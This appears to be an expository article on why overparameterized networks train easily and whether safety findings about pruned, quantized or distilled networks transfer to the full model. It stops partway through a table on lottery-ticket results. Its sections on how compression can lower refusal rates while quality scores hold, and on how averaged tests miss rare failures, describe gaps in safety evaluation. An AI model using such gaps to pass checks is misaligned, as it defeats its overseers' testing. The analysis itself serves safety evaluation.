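# Why extra parameters make neural networks easier to train, and whether findings about pruned networks hold for the full ones

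## Extra parameters, reduced networks and the question of transfer

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Its parameters are adjustable numbers called weights and biases. Weights set how strongly each neuron's output feeds into the next layer, and biases shift the level at which a neuron responds. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A toy network in a theoretical study may have a few dozen parameters, while a large language model has many billions.

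Many of these parameters look redundant. Wide networks, with many neurons in each layer, train more easily than narrow ones and reach lower error, yet engineers can often delete most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes both facts as evidence that redundant parameters help the search for a good solution. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) notes that compact networks trained from the start had not reached competitive accuracy. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) still describes this difficulty. Large networks do contain sparse ones that train well alone from the right starting weights (the lottery ticket hypothesis), but finding them takes information from training the large network first.

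The small network that remains after deletion is also easier to analyse, but studying or verifying it in place of the large one assumes that the deleted weights were useful only during training. A small loss of average accuracy does not establish this, because those weights may have determined the network's answers on inputs that accuracy tests seldom contain.

### Training as a search over a landscape

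Suppose there are n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and write f_θ for the network with parameters θ. The training loss is the average error over the examples,

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where ℓ measures the distance between the desired and the actual output, for instance as a squared difference. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇F, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and steps the opposite way: θ_new = θ − η∇F(θ), with η the step size. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, describes as the same step taken with the gradient for one randomly chosen example, or for a small batch. Each step is then much cheaper and somewhat noisy.

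The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the parameters. It is like a terrain whose height is the loss, with one horizontal direction for each parameter. A global minimum is a point with no lower point anywhere, while a local minimum has no lower point nearby. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in each direction, which usually distinguishes minima from saddle points.

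Sun, Li and colleagues use the example of a network with two weights in sequence, v and w, that turns an input x into vwx. The only training example pairs input 1 with output 1, so the loss is (vw − 1)². The loss is zero along two curved valleys, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Between them, at v = w = 0, is a saddle point where the loss is 1. The Hessian there has curvature −2 along the line v = w, where the loss falls toward the valleys, and +2 along v = −w, where it rises. On the valley floor at v = w = 1, the curvature is 4 across the valley and 0 along it, because raising v while lowering w to keep vw = 1 leaves the function unchanged.

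A single weight could represent the same function, and its loss landscape would be a simple bowl, so the extra weight doesn't help here. But it shows that flat directions arise because different parameter values can give the same function. Wide networks have many such directions.

### Two meanings of overparameterization

The word overparameterization has two senses, and results about one may not hold for the other. In the first, a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes fitting N examples exactly as solving N equations f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, which have many solutions when the number of parameters is much larger than N. Training finds one of these solutions, and which one it finds affects the network's outputs for inputs outside the training set.

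The second sense concerns width. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, call a network overparameterized if it is wider than the minimum needed for some setting of the weights to compute a given function exactly. They explicitly distinguish this from definitions that compare the number of parameters with the amount of data.

For real tasks nobody knows that smallest width, so researchers build tasks where they know an upper limit on it. They fix a target network, use it to label a set of inputs, and train a second network, the learner, to imitate it (many papers call the pair teacher and student). *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the overparameterization ratio as the learner's number of hidden neurons divided by the target's. At a ratio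 of 1 the learner is large enough, since copying the target's weights would bring its loss to zero.

Parameter counts show how far the two senses can diverge. In this set-up, a target with two inputs and four hidden neurons has 17 parameters, and a learner with eight hidden neurons has 33. With 10,000 labelled training points, that learner is twice as wide as the function requires but has about 300 examples per parameter. Conversely, a network with a million parameters may fit a thousand examples perfectly and still be too narrow to represent the function that produced them.

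A learner can be large enough to match its target and still fail to do so in training. Sandbrink and colleagues count a run as a success only if the loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸, and at a ratio of 1 many runs fail. In one case they analyse, with two neurons whose outputs carry opposite signs, both learner neurons can line up with the same target neuron and leave the other unmatched. Gradient descent then stays there because this configuration is a local minimum. The difficulty also depends on the target. Learners of equal size can match some targets, while learners twice as wide rarely match others. We can therefore infer little about whether training can find a small network that matches the target from the fact that one exists. Theories of overparameterization try to explain this gap between what a network can represent and what training can find.

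### Ways of obtaining a reduced network

The full network is the complete trained network, before anyone removes or substitutes anything. A reduced network is any smaller stand-in for it.

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero or removes whole neurons. A mask of zeros and ones records which weights are removed and which are kept, and the kept part is called a subnetwork. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), which presents a method for certifying that a compressed network behaves like the original, treats pruning as the optimization problem of finding the pruned network with the highest accuracy on a data set within a budget. That objective does not include agreement with the full network, so a pruned network would score just as well if it made the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

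Quantization keeps all of a network's weights but stores them in fewer bits, typically as small integers instead of floating-point numbers. This reduces memory use but not the number of parameters, and it adds rounding error throughout the network. A quantized network, like a pruned one, may not behave like the original.

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model, the student, to match the outputs of the large one, the teacher. In *Generalization bounds via distillation*, Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021) measure how closely the two networks match by the average distance between their output probabilities, and look for a simpler network that keeps this distance small.

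A minimal network is one that researchers build or train to be as small as the task allows. It may share no weights or training history with the full network, so any claim that the two are alike beyond performing the same task needs separate evidence.

### What safety researchers do with reduced networks

Formal verification is one of three kinds of safety analysis that become easier on a smaller network. It proves that the outputs meet a condition for every input in a specified region, for example that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the label the network gives it. The computation it requires grows steeply with the size of the network. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) therefore prunes the network before using a solver, and gives a theorem for transferring the resulting certificate to the original network.

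Behavioural testing runs the network on many inputs and counts the violations, such as harmful requests that a language model fulfils when it should refuse. Each run takes less compute on a reduced network. In circuit tracing, researchers look inside the network for a circuit, a subset of its components said to carry out a particular behaviour. They have fewer candidates to examine when most of the components have been removed.

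### From the reduced network to the full one

Transfer means inferring that the full network has a property because the reduced network has it. When the property is a requirement on outputs, one can state exactly what this inference depends on.

Let f be the full network and g the reduced one, and draw inputs from some distribution. Suppose g violates a requirement on at most a share e of the inputs, and f and g give different outputs on at most a share d. Then f violates the requirement on at most a share e + d. Whenever f violates it, either g gives the same output and so violates it too, which happens on at most a share e of the inputs, or g gives a different output, which happens on at most a share d.

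With e = 0.1% and d = 5%, the limit for the full network is 5.1%. Out of a million inputs, g fails on at most 1,000 and the two networks differ on at most 50,000, so f could fail on as many as 51,000. The two measurements can't rule this out, because f might fail on every input where it differs from g, though it might also fail on none of them. Improving g further would hardly lower the limit, which would still be 5% even if the reduced network had no failures. Showing by this method that f fails on at most 0.2% of inputs requires disagreement below 0.2%, which is much harder to achieve than similar accuracy.

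Hsu and colleagues prove nearly this result for ordinary classification errors. The chance that f misclassifies an input is at most twice the expected distance between the output probabilities of f and g, plus twice a term for the error of g. The factors of two come from working with probabilities instead of final answers. They also point out that one can estimate the distance without labels, by running both networks on a set of inputs.

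The simple bound rests on two conditions. The first is that both shares refer to the same distribution of inputs. If a tester measures e on everyday requests and d on a curated benchmark, their sum gives no bound. A looser bound can sometimes account for the mismatch. Hsu and colleagues estimate disagreement on artificially generated inputs and multiply it by the largest ratio of an input's probability density in the real distribution to its density in the generated one. In their sampling scheme this factor is about 4 for large samples. A measured disagreement of 5% could then mean up to 20% on real inputs, and the limit in the example would rise from 5.1% to 20.1%.

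The other condition is that the input and output together determine whether the network meets the requirement. Claims about internal workings do not meet this condition. Sareen and colleagues describe copying a neuron and dividing its outgoing weights between the two copies, either equally or 90 to 10. The wider network computes exactly the same function, so d is zero on every distribution. Yet the claim that a single neuron carries a given signal can be true of the narrow network and false of the wide one, so even exact agreement in outputs does not establish that a finding about circuits transfers.

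The value of d also depends on what counts as an output. Two language models seldom produce identical text, so d would be close to 100% if every difference counted. Testers can instead compare verdicts, such as whether each model refused. The same argument holds, but d then applies only to that requirement, and testers have to measure it again for each new one.

### Averages, rare inputs and the worst case

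Matching accuracy is the usual evidence that compression did no harm, but it only loosely limits d, the share of inputs on which the two networks give different answers. They can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so d lies between the difference of their error rates and the sum. Hooker and colleagues pruned half the weights of an image classifier, and its average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, fell from 76.68% to 75.87%. For two networks with exactly those accuracies, d could be anywhere from 0.81% to 47.45%.

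Their comparison shows that the change was more than a slight, uniform degradation. They trained 30 networks of each kind and took each kind's most frequent label for every image. The two kinds' labels differed on 2,193 images, about 4.4% of the test set. This is a difference between two populations of networks, so it is not d for any one pair, but it far exceeds the drop in accuracy. They also found that the damage was greatest on unusual examples.

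A network can have high average accuracy and still fail on rare inputs. If emergencies make up 0.1% of a test set, a network can get all of them wrong and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The e + d bound has the same weakness. A limit of 5.1% over all inputs allows total failure within any group that makes up less than 5.1% of them, and many situations that matter for safety are much rarer than that.

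A worst-case property must hold for every input in a region. Li and colleagues define the corresponding similarity between two networks f and g as |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x, where ε is a fixed tolerance. They consider this too strict for many uses, because a single deviating input violates it and because it does not distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. Their alternative requires the tolerance to hold on at least a share γ of the inputs, not all of them. In its general form, the definition measures this share by volume of the input space, and the inputs a deployed system receives may occupy a tiny part of that volume.

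Whether a guarantee is adequate depends largely on who chooses the inputs. For a sensor that reads ordinary road scenes, a low failure rate over a representative sample is informative. But an attacker can search for any failures that exist and submit the same one repeatedly, so security claims need worst-case certificates, which require a bound on the gap between f and g at every permitted input.

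### When the compressed network is the one in use

In practice, developers often test a full model f, then deploy a compressed copy g on cheaper hardware, so they must infer g's behavior from f's. The same argument applies in this direction because disagreement is symmetric. If f violates the requirement on at most 0.1% of inputs and the disagreement rate d is 5%, g may violate it on up to 5.1%.

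*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantized versions of six language models, none much above seven billion parameters, with their higher-precision originals. In nine cases, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Some milder formats changed the refusal rate by less than three points, so quantization alone does not explain the drop. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar case, in which storing a model in 4-bit integers lowered its score on a medical accuracy test by 1.7% and its refusal rate by 17.8%.

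A similar problem arises in regulation. Under the European Union's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed one partly because it scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks. That status can exempt the developer from giving outside evaluators access to the model. The code also requires that the two models have no known differences, including in their safety mitigations, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. This second requirement is especially important for a compressed copy, which may refuse fewer requests without any change in its capability scores.

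A 68-point fall in the refusal rate means that the full and quantized models respond differently to at least 68% of the test prompts, with one refusing and the other not. With disagreement this large, a clean result for either model doesn't show that the other would also get one.

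## What theorems say about the loss landscape of wide networks

Theorists use "overparameterized" in two senses. In the first, a network has more parameters than outputs to fit, and theorists can prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough. In the second, a network is wider than its target function requires, and they can work out how the extra neurons affect the minima and saddle points. Both sets of results leave gaps when applied to networks of the size that people actually train.

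### A gradient that vanishes only at zero loss

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, give a convergence argument that is short enough to follow in full. Take n examples with one output each and a network with p parameters. Let rᵢ = f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i, and use half the sum of squared errors as the loss:

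L(θ) = ½ Σ rᵢ² = ½‖r‖².

Let J be the n × p matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the i-th output with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, ∇L = Jᵀr, so

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr, where K = JJᵀ.

The matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product between the gradients of outputs i and j, which measures how far a parameter change that raises one output also raises the other. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖², and therefore

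‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λL.

Suppose λ stays above some positive number μ in a region of parameter space. Then the gradient can be zero there only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no saddle points and no local minima other than global ones.

The same inequality gives the speed of training. If the curvature of the loss is at most β and the step size η is at most 1/β, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². Combining this with the inequality gives

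L(θ_new) ≤ L(θ) − (η/2)‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ (1 − ημ) L(θ).

With μ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, each step removes at least 5% of the remaining loss, so 135 steps cut it by at least a factor of a thousand.

The steps also get shorter as the loss falls. Let M be the fastest rate at which the vector of outputs can change as the parameters move. Each step has length η‖∇L‖, which is at most ηM‖r‖. Since ‖r‖ shrinks geometrically, the step lengths add up to at most 2M‖r₀‖/μ, where r₀ is the initial error vector. So λ only has to stay above μ inside a ball of that radius around the starting point. The argument also proves that the ball contains a zero-loss solution, rather than assuming that one exists. Liu and colleagues also prove a version for stochastic gradient descent, which holds with high probability and needs a larger ball.

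### Counting parameters against outputs

The kernel K is an n × n matrix, but its rank cannot exceed p. If the network has fewer parameters than outputs to fit, K always has a zero eigenvalue, so no positive μ exists anywhere and the argument doesn't apply. A classifier with ten output values and 1,000 training examples has 10,000 outputs to fit, so the argument requires at least 10,000 parameters. Even that many may not be enough, because if two training inputs are identical, two rows of J are identical and λ is zero however many parameters the network has.

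When p exceeds n, the points where λ = 0 typically form a set of dimension n − 1. Adding parameters raises the dimension of the whole space but not of this set, so the set takes up a smaller part of the space. In the two-weight network vwx, the gradient of the output on the only example is (w, v), so K is the single number v² + w², which is zero only at the saddle point, v = w = 0.

Extra parameters also tend to even out K's eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix J of independent Gaussian entries, using a known bound on the expected logarithm of the ratio between K's largest and smallest eigenvalues. For 1,000 outputs, the bound is about 17.4 with 1,001 parameters and about 6.4 with 2,000. A real network's gradients are not independent random numbers, so this is only a guide to what to expect.

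The inequality cannot hold over the whole parameter space of most networks. Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, points out that it would make every stationary point a global minimum and effectively rule out disconnected minima, which many networks must have because of their symmetries. Swapping two hidden neurons, for instance, moves the parameters to a different point without changing the function. Any guarantee of this kind can therefore cover only a neighbourhood of the starting point.

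### How width holds the kernel steady

A positive λ at the start is not sufficient, because K changes as the parameters move. How fast it changes depends on the second derivatives of the outputs, and great width makes these small. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons shows why. In the scaling that these theorems use, it computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its summed input. Each neuron contributes about 1/m to an entry of K, since K multiplies two gradients that each carry a factor 1/√m. There are m neurons, so the total stays roughly the same size as the network widens. The second derivatives behave differently. Those that involve two different neurons are zero, and those within one neuron are of order 1/√m. Their matrix breaks up into small separate blocks, and its largest eigenvalue is only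 as large as that of the largest block. Over a ball of fixed radius, K therefore drifts by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so a network a hundred times wider has a kernel that drifts about a tenth as much.

For deeper networks with random Gaussian starting weights, Liu and colleagues combine an earlier bound on the second derivatives with the convergence argument. If the network is wide enough, λ keeps most of its initial value throughout training, and gradient descent converges to zero loss at a geometric rate. The initial λ is positive with high probability if the network is wide and the training data are not degenerate.

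The difficulty with the theorem is the width it requires. With D hidden layers, this width grows in proportion to n/μ^(6D+2), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that depends on the gap between μ and the initial λ. Halving μ multiplies this factor by 256 for one hidden layer and by about a million for three. These widths suffice for the proof, but narrower networks may converge for reasons it doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues note that convergence doesn't require a nearly constant kernel. With a nonlinear output layer, the kernel can change a good deal, but they still obtain the inequality if the slope of the output function stays away from zero.

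Two more of the theorem's assumptions often fail in practice. It requires twice-differentiable activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU, max(0, z), though the authors expect the result to carry over. It also requires an exact fit to the training data, and very large models often train on so much data that no exact fit exists. For these cases the paper proposes a weaker condition, under which the inequality holds wherever the loss exceeds some threshold ε. Gradient descent then gets below ε at the same geometric rate. It is a conjecture that many large systems satisfy this condition along their training path.

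### The dimension of the solution set

The convergence argument shows that there is a solution near the starting parameters, but an overparameterized network generally has a continuum of solutions. Each smooth equation typically lowers the dimension by one, so the n equations f_θ(xᵢ) = yᵢ in p parameters leave a set of dimension p − n. *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that, for networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of this dimension if it has any points, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. For k outputs per example, the dimension is p − kn.

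A network with a million parameters and a thousand scalar examples would thus have a solution surface of 999,000 dimensions. At a typical point on this surface, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zeros, so the loss rises in only n = 1,000 independent directions. The valleys of the two-weight network follow the same rule, with p = 2 and n = 1.

Cooper shows that the surface is not empty for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and whose activation function is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones. For a million examples, that means a layer of at least a million neurons. This width is again sufficient, but much narrower networks may fit the data too.

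The surface of solutions is usually curved, so Liu and colleagues do not rely on convexity. A loss is convex if, between any two points, it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (2, ½) are both solutions, but their midpoint (1.5, 0.75) gives an output of 1.125 instead of 1, so the loss there is positive. The same happens between any two solutions in one valley, however close together they are. The standard theory of convex optimization therefore does not apply even very near a solution, but the inequality between gradient and loss can still hold there.

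If a network stays on Cooper's surface throughout pruning, its training loss remains zero. But the theorem doesn't limit how often the pruned network disagrees with the full one on new inputs, so it doesn't show that findings about the pruned network hold for the full one.

A large solution surface also doesn't rule out poor local minima elsewhere in the landscape. And Cooper's count doesn't apply to some networks that have a continuum of solutions. One is the learner with 33 parameters and 10,000 examples. Its kernel always has zero eigenvalues, and p − n is negative, but its solutions still form continuous families because it has twice as many neurons as the target function needs.

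### Splitting a neuron

Those families arise from an operation that Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, analysed for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The operation copies a hidden neuron along with its incoming weights w, which include its bias as the weight on a constant input. It then splits the neuron's outgoing weight v between the two neurons as gv and (1 − g)v, where g can be any real number, including a negative one.

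The function does not change, because

gv φ(w·x) + (1 − g)v φ(w·x) = v φ(w·x).

Now suppose the small network is at a point where its gradient is zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to an outgoing weight is Σ rᵢ φ(w·xᵢ), which is the same for both copies as for the original neuron, so it is still zero. For the incoming weights, the original derivative is multiplied by g for the first copy and by 1 − g for the second, so these derivatives are zero too. Every stationary point of the small network therefore becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one, with one point for each value of g.

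If the small network has zero loss, every point on the line is a global minimum, and the line is one of the flat directions that extra width creates. The more important case for training is a local minimum where the small network still makes errors. A network with an additional neuron may do better, but only if the loss decreases along some path leading off the line.

To look for one, move the two copies apart. Shift the incoming weights of the first by (1 − g)u and those of the second by −gu, for some direction u. To first order the effects on the output cancel, since the first copy contributes g(1 − g) and the second −(1 − g)g. The second-order effects add up, and the loss changes by approximately

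½ g(1 − g) uᵀAu, where A = v Σ rᵢ φ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Suppose uᵀAu = −1 for some u. With an even split (g = ½), g(1 − g) is ¼ and the loss falls by 0.125, so the minimum of the small network has become a saddle point of the larger one. With g = 1.5, g(1 − g) is −0.75, and the same movement raises the loss by 0.375.

Whether any part of the line stays a trap depends on A. Fukumizu and Amari proved the following for a local minimum at which the small network's loss curves upward in every direction:

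| Eigenvalues of A | 0 < g < 1 | g < 0 or g > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minima | Saddle points |
| All negative | Saddle points | Local minima |
| Some of each | Saddle points | Saddle points |

An extra neuron thus creates a way out of a bad minimum, often from every point on the line, but it doesn't always remove the minimum. With a single input and no bias, A is a number, so unless it is zero, part of the line consists of local minima. With many inputs, A has many eigenvalues, and local minima remain on the line only if all of them have the same sign.

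A line that contains both local minima and saddle points also explains why the loss often stays level for a long time during training and then drops suddenly. The stretch of local minima attracts nearby parameters. When training uses one example at a time, the noise makes them wander along this stretch, and the loss doesn't change because the network computes the same function at every point. Eventually they reach the saddle points and escape, and the loss drops.

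A learner can also get stuck permanently. Sandbrink and colleagues analysed a local minimum in which two learner neurons fit one target neuron, and this minimum resembles the attractive part of such a line.

### Counting minima and saddles

Splitting creates both new global minima and new saddle points. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) counted both to see which grow faster in number. They assume that there is a smallest width r at which the network can reach zero loss, and that it has only one solution at that width, apart from reorderings of the neurons. Since r neurons have r! orderings, the network of width r has r! isolated global minima.

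Adding one neuron is enough to connect all the zero-loss solutions that differ only in the order of their neurons. If the extra neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output, so they can change until they match those of a useful neuron. The useful neuron's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the extra one, with the sum of the two held constant, until the original neuron becomes the spare. The loss stays at zero throughout, and repeating these swaps can produce any ordering of the neurons. Experiments have also found low-loss paths between large networks that were trained separately.

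In a network of width m > r, the global minima form flat pieces, each of which is a subspace with a particular assignment of learner neurons to roles. Some neurons are copies of the r necessary ones, and others belong to groups whose outputs cancel. The inherited critical points come from networks narrower than r. Each stationary point of a network of width q < r produces as many subspaces as there are ways to assign m neurons to q roles with no role left empty. That number is

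G(q, m) = Σ (−1)^(q−i) C(q, i) i^m, summed over i from 1 to q,

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of q.

For a required width of four, and one stationary point at each narrower width, the formulas of Şimşek and colleagues give these counts:

| Learner width | Subspaces of global minima | Inherited critical subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 51 |
| 5 | 360 | 181 |
| 6 | 3,720 | 603 |
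| 8 | 287,784 | 6,051 |

At exactly the required width, the inherited subspaces outnumber the global minima, but at twice that width the global minima outnumber them by almost 48 to 1. For larger targets, global minima become the majority at a larger multiple of the required width. On the same assumption, this multiple is about 1.4 when r = 30, and it approaches 1.47 as r grows. With more hidden layers, the more numerous kind outnumbers the other by a larger factor, because the ratios for the separate layers multiply. In a network with three hidden layers, each with a required width of four, the ratio of subspaces inherited from width three to global minima is 3.4 at width four and 0.07 at width five.

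These numbers do not directly give the chances of success. Şimşek and colleagues trained learners from 50 random starting points to imitate a target with four hidden neurons. Learners with 45 neurons always found a global minimum, while those with five did so only some of the time, even though global minima already lead by about two to one in the table at that width. A count of subspaces does not measure how large a region of starting points leads to each one, and all the subspaces are tiny compared with the full parameter space. The experiment fits the general trend that wider networks fail less often, but not a sharp threshold at the crossing. The trend also fits the lottery ticket account, in which wide networks succeed because they are more likely to contain a subnetwork with favourable starting weights.

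If the narrow network's stationary point is a strict saddle, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction, every inherited copy is a strict saddle too. Ma explains that if all saddles have a clearly downward direction, stochastic gradient descent and several other methods reach a local minimum in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. Plain gradient descent can still take exponentially long near some saddles. The 2021 paper left open whether all the inherited points in wide networks are strict saddles, and whether other critical points exist that do not come from symmetry.

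In one experiment from the same paper, a reduced network matches the full one up to numerical error. Şimşek and colleagues chose an activation function that allows no symmetries beyond those already described, and trained 50 networks of width ten to fit a target network of width four. All reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a target neuron or part of a group whose outputs cancel. Merging the copies and deleting the cancelling groups leaves a four-neuron network that computes the same function, so any property of the full network's outputs also holds for the reduced network's outputs.

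The theorem behind this result applies only in a special case. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the loss must cover every possible input, whereas real training uses a finite sample. The theorem also excludes two standard activation functions, softplus and the sigmoid, because they have additional symmetries.

### How splitting changes the curvature

Minima also differ in how easy they are to approach, which a count of them doesn't measure. Near a minimum, gradient descent is slow when the curvature differs greatly between directions. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, a step size above 0.02 overshoots by a growing amount in the steep direction, while a step size of 0.02 removes only 2% of the remaining distance per step in the shallow one. The ratio of the largest to the smallest positive curvature, here 100, is called the condition number.

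Sareen and colleagues proved in 2026 that splitting a neuron rescales these curvatures. For example, a neuron at a zero-loss minimum might have curvature 100 along its incoming weight, 1 along its outgoing weight and no interaction between the two. If we copy the neuron and give each copy half of the outgoing weight, the output responds half as strongly to each incoming weight. When both incoming weights move together by a total distance of one, each moves by 1/√2, and the combined response is 1/√2 of the original. Curvature depends on the square of the response, so it falls from 100 to 50. The output responds to each outgoing weight as strongly as before, so moving both together by a total distance of one multiplies the response by √2 and doubles that curvature from 1 to 2. The condition number therefore falls from 100 to 25. The split also creates two new directions with zero curvature.

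An even split into m copies divides the incoming curvature by m and multiplies the outgoing curvature by m. In this example ten copies would be ideal, since both curvatures would then equal 10. Uneven splits work less well. A 90-to-10 split multiplies the incoming curvature by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the curvatures become 82 and 2, and the condition number is 41.

In general, if H is the Hessian before the split, the positive eigenvalues of the new Hessian are those of HS, where S is a diagonal matrix with one scaling factor for each original weight. Numerical analysts call this rescaling diagonal preconditioning, and optimizers such as Adam do something similar by giving each parameter its own step size.

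The rescaling can also worsen the condition number. If the incoming curvature were 1 and the outgoing curvature 100, an even split would give 0.5 and 200, raising the condition number to 400. ReLU networks also allow the reverse operation, dividing the incoming weights and copying the outgoing one, which would give 2 and 50. In other cases no split helps much, because the steepest and shallowest directions each mix many weights, and a separate factor for each weight cannot rescale the two directions independently. Sareen and colleagues measured the directions of curvature in small trained networks and found that these directions, particularly the steepest, were more closely aligned with individual weights than random directions would be.

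The theorem proves only that well-conditioned minima exist among the many that compute the same function. It does not prove that gradient descent tends to reach them, and the formula is exact only at zero loss. The experiments suggest that wide networks are better conditioned in practice. As fully connected learners trained on a fixed target were made wider, the condition number fell steadily and training took fewer steps. Conditioning also improved with width in convolutional networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, even though these networks could not fit the data completely. The theorem does not cover that case, so either the mechanism extends beyond it or something else about width improves the conditioning.

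### The chance of starting near a minimum

Splitting might also help by increasing the share of random starting points that lie close to a global minimum. An extra neuron makes this harder because more parameters have to be right. But it also adds global minima, because any of the neurons could be the one that splits, and every share g between 0 and 1 gives another minimum.

Sareen and colleagues worked out the balance for networks with one input and one output. Let P_m be the probability that a random network of width m starts with a loss within ε of a global minimum. They show that

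P_(m+1)/P_m ≥ 0.156 · s · (m + 1)² · ((m + 1)/m)^m · (ε/C)^(1/4),

where s is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights of the target, and C bounds how steeply the loss rises along the flattest direction that the split creates. With s = C = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the right-hand side first exceeds 1 at m = 15. From that width on, an additional neuron is certain to raise the probability.

The probability is tiny either way. For m = 15 and the same ε, the derivation puts P_m at roughly 10⁻⁹⁹ if the determinant of the Hessian is 1. No training run succeeds by starting that close to a solution, so the result matters mainly as a sign that global minima take up more of the space around typical starting points in the wider network. The bound strictly covers only the first neuron added beyond the width the target requires, because the derivation assumes that the smaller network has no flat directions. That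 assumption holds at the required width but fails once the network has a spare neuron.

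## Pruning experiments and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruned networks usually do worse than the full network when retrained from new random weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that many of them train well if each remaining weight is reset to the value it had before the full network was trained.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Let θ₀ be the random starting weights of a network f(x; θ). Suppose that stochastic gradient descent brings the loss on held-out validation data to its minimum at step j, where the test accuracy is a. Now take a mask m and train the subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ θ) on the same data, starting from m ⊙ θ₀. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the removed weights stay at zero throughout. Let j′ and a′ be the step and accuracy at which this subnetwork reaches its own minimum. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that some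 mask exists with

j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|,

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights the mask keeps and |θ| is the total. Such a subnetwork is a winning ticket. The three conditions cover training time, accuracy and size, but none of them requires the ticket to give the same answers as the full network.

Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that gradient descent in a dense network finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that dense networks train easily because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They label this conjecture as untested. It could be false even if the lottery ticket hypothesis is true, since a network may contain a winning ticket but train well for another reason. Later experiments test the conjecture separately.

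### Iterative magnitude pruning

To find winning tickets, Frankle and Carbin used a procedure now known as iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, remove the 20% of the surviving weights that have the smallest absolute values, and record this in the mask.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

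Each round keeps about 80% of the remaining weights, so about 21% are left after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. Finding a very small ticket therefore takes about fifteen training runs. A one-shot variant uses less compute because it trains once and removes all the unwanted weights together. It also finds winning tickets, but the iterative procedure finds smaller ones.

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and a fully connected network with 266,000 weights. Frankle and Carbin averaged five trials at each level of pruning. Tickets learned faster as they shrank, down to about 21% of the weights. At that size, the validation loss reached its minimum 38% earlier than in the full network. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, more than 0.3 percentage points above the original. At 3.6%, or roughly 9,500 weights, speed and accuracy had fallen back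 to the full network's level.

They then kept the masks but drew new starting weights from the same distribution, three times for each ticket. At 21% of the weights, the original ticket reached its minimum validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the redrawn networks and was half a percentage point more accurate. The redrawn networks became less accurate than the full network at about this size, whereas the original tickets did not until 2.9%.

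All these networks, including the redrawn ones, reached 100% accuracy on the training data as long as they kept at least 5% of their weights. So on MNIST, the favourable starting weights affected how quickly a sparse network learned and how well it did on new images, but not whether it could fit the training set. Theorems about convergence to zero training loss do not address this difference.

### Harder tasks and larger networks

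The advantage was larger for three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Frankle and Carbin's best results, with the share of remaining weights in brackets.

| Network | Largest speed-up | Largest gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
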